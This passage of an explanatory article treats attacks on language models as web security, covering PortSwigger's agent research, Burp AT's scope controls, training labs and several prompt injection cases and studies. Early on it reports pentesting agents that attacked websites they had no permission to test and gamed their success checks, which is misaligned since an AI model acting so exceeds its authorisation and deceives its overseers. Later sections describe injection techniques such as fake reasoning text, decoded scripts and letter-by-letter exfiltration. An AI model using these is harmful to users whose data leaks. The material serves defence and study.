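Kettle says that neither he nor the system would have made this discovery alone. He concludes that AI can do novel security research autonomously, and that a researcher adds most by joining in at exactly one point, the cascade. That is a fair description of the finished system, but building it took his expertise at every stage, from choosing a subject he could judge to designing the test for a successful attack.

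### Agents that strayed and cheated

The weaponization agents were poor at desync attacks at first. They often sent two requests, received two responses and reported a vulnerability, although this is how HTTP normally works. Explaining the mistake in the prompt didn't fix it. The agents also treated reusing a connection as necessary, and gave up when Kettle removed that option. He solved the problem by giving them a version of the option that did nothing.

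After Kettle had made the agents less cautious, they sometimes switched to a different website that they had no permission to attack, even though nobody had planted instructions telling them to. A company that runs such an agent therefore needs to enforce the list of permitted targets even when every page the agent reads is harmless.

The agents also found ways to pass the success check when their attacks had failed. They wrote their own attack scripts from a template, so Kettle moved the part that judged the result into code they couldn't edit. They still had to tell this code how to recognise a victim's response, and some supplied a description that matched the attacker's own response instead. Kettle added more checks until the system produced no false positives. He also started each step with a fresh context containing only evidence and scripts, so that bad reasoning in one step couldn't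 spread to the next.

Kettle doesn't say whether the agents' reasoning showed any intent to deceive, and it made little difference for his purposes. An agent rewarded or prompted to reach a goal may pass the test for that goal without reaching it, so the test needs to be somewhere the agent can't change it, and the test's inputs need checking too.

### Burp AT

PortSwigger applies similar reasoning to Burp AT, its commercial testing agent, which entered public beta on 27 July 2026. Burp AT is separate from the HTTP Terminator, which Kettle calls unsuitable for a commercial product. He says the project influenced Burp AT's design and that the company passes on valuable discoveries to customers as "skills", which are reusable methods for the agent to follow.

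In the vendor's own account of Burp AT's controls, *From capable AI models to trusted security testing*, Hughes (2026) argues that telling an agent to stay in scope does not enforce scope, and that a second model supervising the first has the same weakness. Hughes says that in Burp AT, the agent proposes an action and Burp's ordinary software decides whether to allow it. Burp blocks requests that break the rules and, depending on the settings, pauses for the user's approval.

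According to PortSwigger's *Burp AT* documentation, users can set permissions for each tool, from requiring approval for every action to letting the agent run autonomously. Burp records the agent's requests and responses alongside the tester's own, so the tester doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of what it did. The documentation tells users to treat each finding as a lead to verify.

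In *Introducing Burp AT*, Hutchings (2026) describes a closed-beta tester who used the agent to examine 66,000 lines of compressed JavaScript, too much to read during a four-day job. The agent helped find a critical vulnerability. Stuttard, the company's founder, says in the same announcement that Burp AT is new and has yet to earn the trust that Burp Suite has.

Enforcing scope in ordinary code is the right response to agents that visit websites outside the test, and Café Security Research found that ARTEX lacked it. Such enforcement would do much less against the comment in the API key lab. The scanner there logged in with its assigned account and posted on the site it was supposed to test, so every request was in scope. A tester who had to approve each action might have noticed the key in the outgoing comment, but one who had let the agent post comments on its own would have found the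 key in the log afterwards.

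## Influence on practitioners and the limits of the web-security approach

Security practitioners noticed the Web LLM attacks course early. The newsletter tl;dr sec put the labs in the headline of an issue that covered dozens of other tools and articles. The course has since reached university students, an OWASP reading list and some bloggers, but it is much harder to tell whether it has made any website safer.

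### Who uses the labs

Feng and Baker-Robinson (2025), in *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum*, describe a course at Portland State University in which students attack all four of PortSwigger's original labs. Before that, the students build a database assistant and find that it will delete a table on request. They also work on the university's own exercises, including one in which a poisoned document about a Pokémon makes an agent run a command.

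OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* lists the labs as free training for beginners. The same table has entries from Hack The Box, TryHackMe, OffSec, the SANS Institute and many others, so the listing shows that OWASP's contributors know about the labs, but not that they prefer them.

People are still writing up their solutions. In *Web Security Academy*, Luke, a master's student at a university in Taiwan, explains in Chinese how he or she solved all four labs between 3 and 8 January 2026. In the lab with the SQL function, Luke asked the chat for Carlos's email address, received it, and then told the chat to delete Carlos's account, rather than simply copying the published answer. yashfren and cyb3r-bo1 (in *PortSwigger*) have written similar walkthroughs.

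A walkthrough shows that somebody finished the labs, but not whether they went on to find a flaw in a real chatbot or build a safer one.

Even if developers have changed their habits, PortSwigger may not be the reason. According to O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the founder of OWASP's LLM list began work on it in spring 2023 and got a first draft by giving ChatGPT examples from OWASP's list of web vulnerabilities and asking for something similar. People were applying web-security ideas to language models before the earliest known mention of PortSwigger's course. OWASP says readers downloaded the 2026 edition of its LLM list more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours. A developer who now encodes a chatbot's replies could have learned this from OWASP or PortSwigger.

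### The yearly Top 10

PortSwigger can also influence the field through its annual list of the top ten web hacking techniques. According to *Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques*, the project dates back to 2006 and PortSwigger took it over in 2017. Security researchers nominate work and vote for fifteen finalists, and a panel of five, including Kettle, then ranks them.

Attacks on language models have so far had little presence in PortSwigger's annual list of top web hacking techniques. Kettle reports 63 nominations in *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2025*, and none of the ten winners attacks a model. The earlier call for nominations lists at least two entries on prompt injection. One hid instructions in the text of GitHub issues and code changes, so that AI agents working on a software project would leak its secrets. The other used indirect injection to make Google's Gemini leak users' documents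 and email. Number nine in *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024* was an attack on ChatGPT, but it stole accounts through a web cache and didn't involve the model.

The list favors new techniques that other researchers can reuse, and Kettle removes nominations that aren't about the web. A very damaging prompt injection attack could fail on both counts, so the results don't mean that the panel considers prompt injection harmless. Kettle has also suggested that nominations fell from 121 to 63 because everyone "got distracted by AI". In April 2026, on Security Weekly's podcast *Top 10 Web Hacking Techniques of 2025 and a Hint for 2026* (2026), he discussed how he expects models and agents to change the next list.

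### The case for treating it as web security

Much of the damage in attacks on language models comes from faults that web testers already know how to find. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) show how an attacker could carry out eight classic web attacks, including SQL injection, XSS and SSRF, through a model or its stored memory. They conclude that the flaw is usually in a part of the application that already accepted input with too few checks, and that the model only carries the attacker's text there.

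One of their examples is an attack on the chat site of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The attacker gave the model a string of apparently random characters to decode. The decoded text was a script, which the chat page then ran. A filter looking for scripts in the user's message could easily have missed it, but output encoding would have made it harmless.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also built a test application, TicketOracle, and tried five SSRF scenarios against seven models. Some were much easier to exploit than others, so changing the model may lower the risk, but the application still needs to check where its requests go.

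The security company Quarkslab found a more serious case while testing a customer's live system. It later rebuilt the flaws in a fictional medical assistant so that it could publish them. The attack went as follows:

1. A tester with an ordinary account asked the assistant a question about their health, and told it to end its answer with a piece of HTML containing a script. The chat page ran the script in the tester's own browser.
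2. The site kept each user's login token in a cookie that scripts could read, so the script could read the tester's token.
3. Every conversation had a predictable web address, and the server would show it to any logged-in user. The tester could therefore send the conversation to somebody else.
4. If an administrator opened the link, the script would run in their browser and send their token to the tester, who could then log in as the administrator.

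Only the first step involves the model. Quarkslab mainly recommends validating and encoding everything the model produces, which would have stopped the script from running. An ownership check on conversations would have stopped the tester from delivering the script to anyone else. Protecting the cookie would have helped less, because a script running in the administrator's browser could still have acted on the site without stealing the token.

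Quarkslab's chain is also a reason to be careful with rankings. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* shows improper output handling, the fault that made this attack possible, falling from fifth place to tenth. OWASP gave incident data 25% of the weight in the new ranking, using 6,639 classifiable incidents from public vulnerability databases. Prompt injection stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that it accounts for relatively few recorded incidents. Labelling may partly explain these results, because someone reporting the chain could reasonably call it XSS, broken access control or prompt injection.

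*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) finds that models revive XSS, CSRF and session hijacking, but places misinformation, leaked system prompts and excessive agency outside conventional web-security frameworks. Excessive agency seems only partly new, since a function that can delete any account is an ordinary permissions problem. The new part is that a stranger can persuade a model to use a function it is permitted to use.

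### Why SQL injection is a bad guide

Suppose a site builds a database query by joining the developer's SQL to whatever a visitor types into a search box. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then more SQL may be able to add a command. The reliable fix is a parameterised query, in which the developer gives the database a statement with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database has already parsed the statement, so it treats the text as a search term even if the text contains SQL.

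A language model receives the developer's instructions and the visitor's text as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no separation between them, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that this makes the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. He says many people with web-security experience assume the two problems are alike. They may then expect a complete fix for prompt injection, which he thinks may never exist.

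He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker doesn't have. Developers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the chance of confusion and the harm it causes.

Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher and OWASP contributor, gave a similar warning at a conference in June 2026. According to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), he said there is still no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries between the system prompt, the user's request and content that an agent retrieves. He added that some familiar controls can fail when an agent does the work. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the agent needed.

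In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation of what goes wrong inside the model. Developers label each stretch of text with a role, such as user, tool output or the model's reasoning. A model should follow a user's commands but treat tool output, such as a web page, as information. To test whether the labels work, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity. They used identical training text under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label.

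They then labelled messages from real users as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, so the style of the writing affected how the models represented the text more than the label did.

In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a private file. Only the text around the command varied, and it sometimes included a statement that the user had written what followed. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials where the classifiers rated the command least like user text, and in 70% where they rated it most like user text. The fake customer message in PortSwigger's jacket review likewise presents injected text as the user's.

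Fake reasoning worked even better than fake user messages. Adding text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the success rate from 2% or less on most models to between 56% and 70%. In separate chat tests, rewording the fake reasoning in a different style but keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

These results are good evidence that role labels were not a security boundary in the models tested. They are weaker evidence about the best current models, because the researchers used the classifiers only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and attacked no model newer than GPT-5. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, quotes the researchers' broader prediction that defence will remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to recognise roles properly.

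Newer models resist these attacks much better. Willison describes a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code, its programming agent. In a public challenge, about 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant running an older Anthropic model.

But in August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code that he says works 80% of the time. It leads the agent to unpack an archive and run code that unexpectedly loads a malicious file from the archive. Like most of the traps for ARTEX, the attack doesn't require the agent to obey a hidden instruction. Low attack success rates are valuable, but a developer who uses parameterised queries doesn't have to estimate how many attacks will succeed.

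### What good permissions leave exposed

PortSwigger's course largely avoids the mistake that David C describes. Its main comparison is with SSRF, which is itself a confused deputy attack, and its defences don't depend on separating instructions from data inside the model. Its rule to treat the model's functions as public matches David C's advice to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to them. PortSwigger and David C do disagree about PortSwigger's more hopeful remark that good integration can get a model to ignore instructions in an email.

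An agent is harder to secure when it needs all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" to do its job, such as an email assistant that uses private information to answer strangers. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. This would work well for an assistant that only summarises messages. But an assistant answering a customer's question about a meeting may need to check a private calendar that the customer isn't allowed to read.

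Meta's "Rule of Two", which Fogel also discussed, would let an agent have any two parts of the trifecta but require human approval for all three. Fogel called it a useful heuristic but said researchers had already shown attacks that need only two parts. Human approval is also less reliable than it sounds. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request during a programming session, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says its automatic checker would have blocked 89% of the requests.

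Limits in ordinary code can help against prompt injection. Anthropic's Claude chatbot has a tool for opening web pages, which originally accepted only addresses from the user, search results or pages it had already opened, so an attacker could not simply use injected text to make Claude put private data into a new address. Ayush Paul got around this limit with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. He asked Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time, and so learned the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it had opened.

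That fix made the tool safer but somewhat less useful. The same tradeoff is harder to make with an email assistant, because it has to send information to other people. The developer can restrict whom the assistant writes to and which records it reads, but it could still send information it is allowed to read to a permitted recipient who shouldn't have it.

Some attacks don't need the assistant to send anything. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model has access only to the CV, and a favourable score is a valid output, so permission checks and output encoding would not stop the attack. The recruiter could read every CV to check the scores, but would then save little time by using the model. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a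 good use for a language model.
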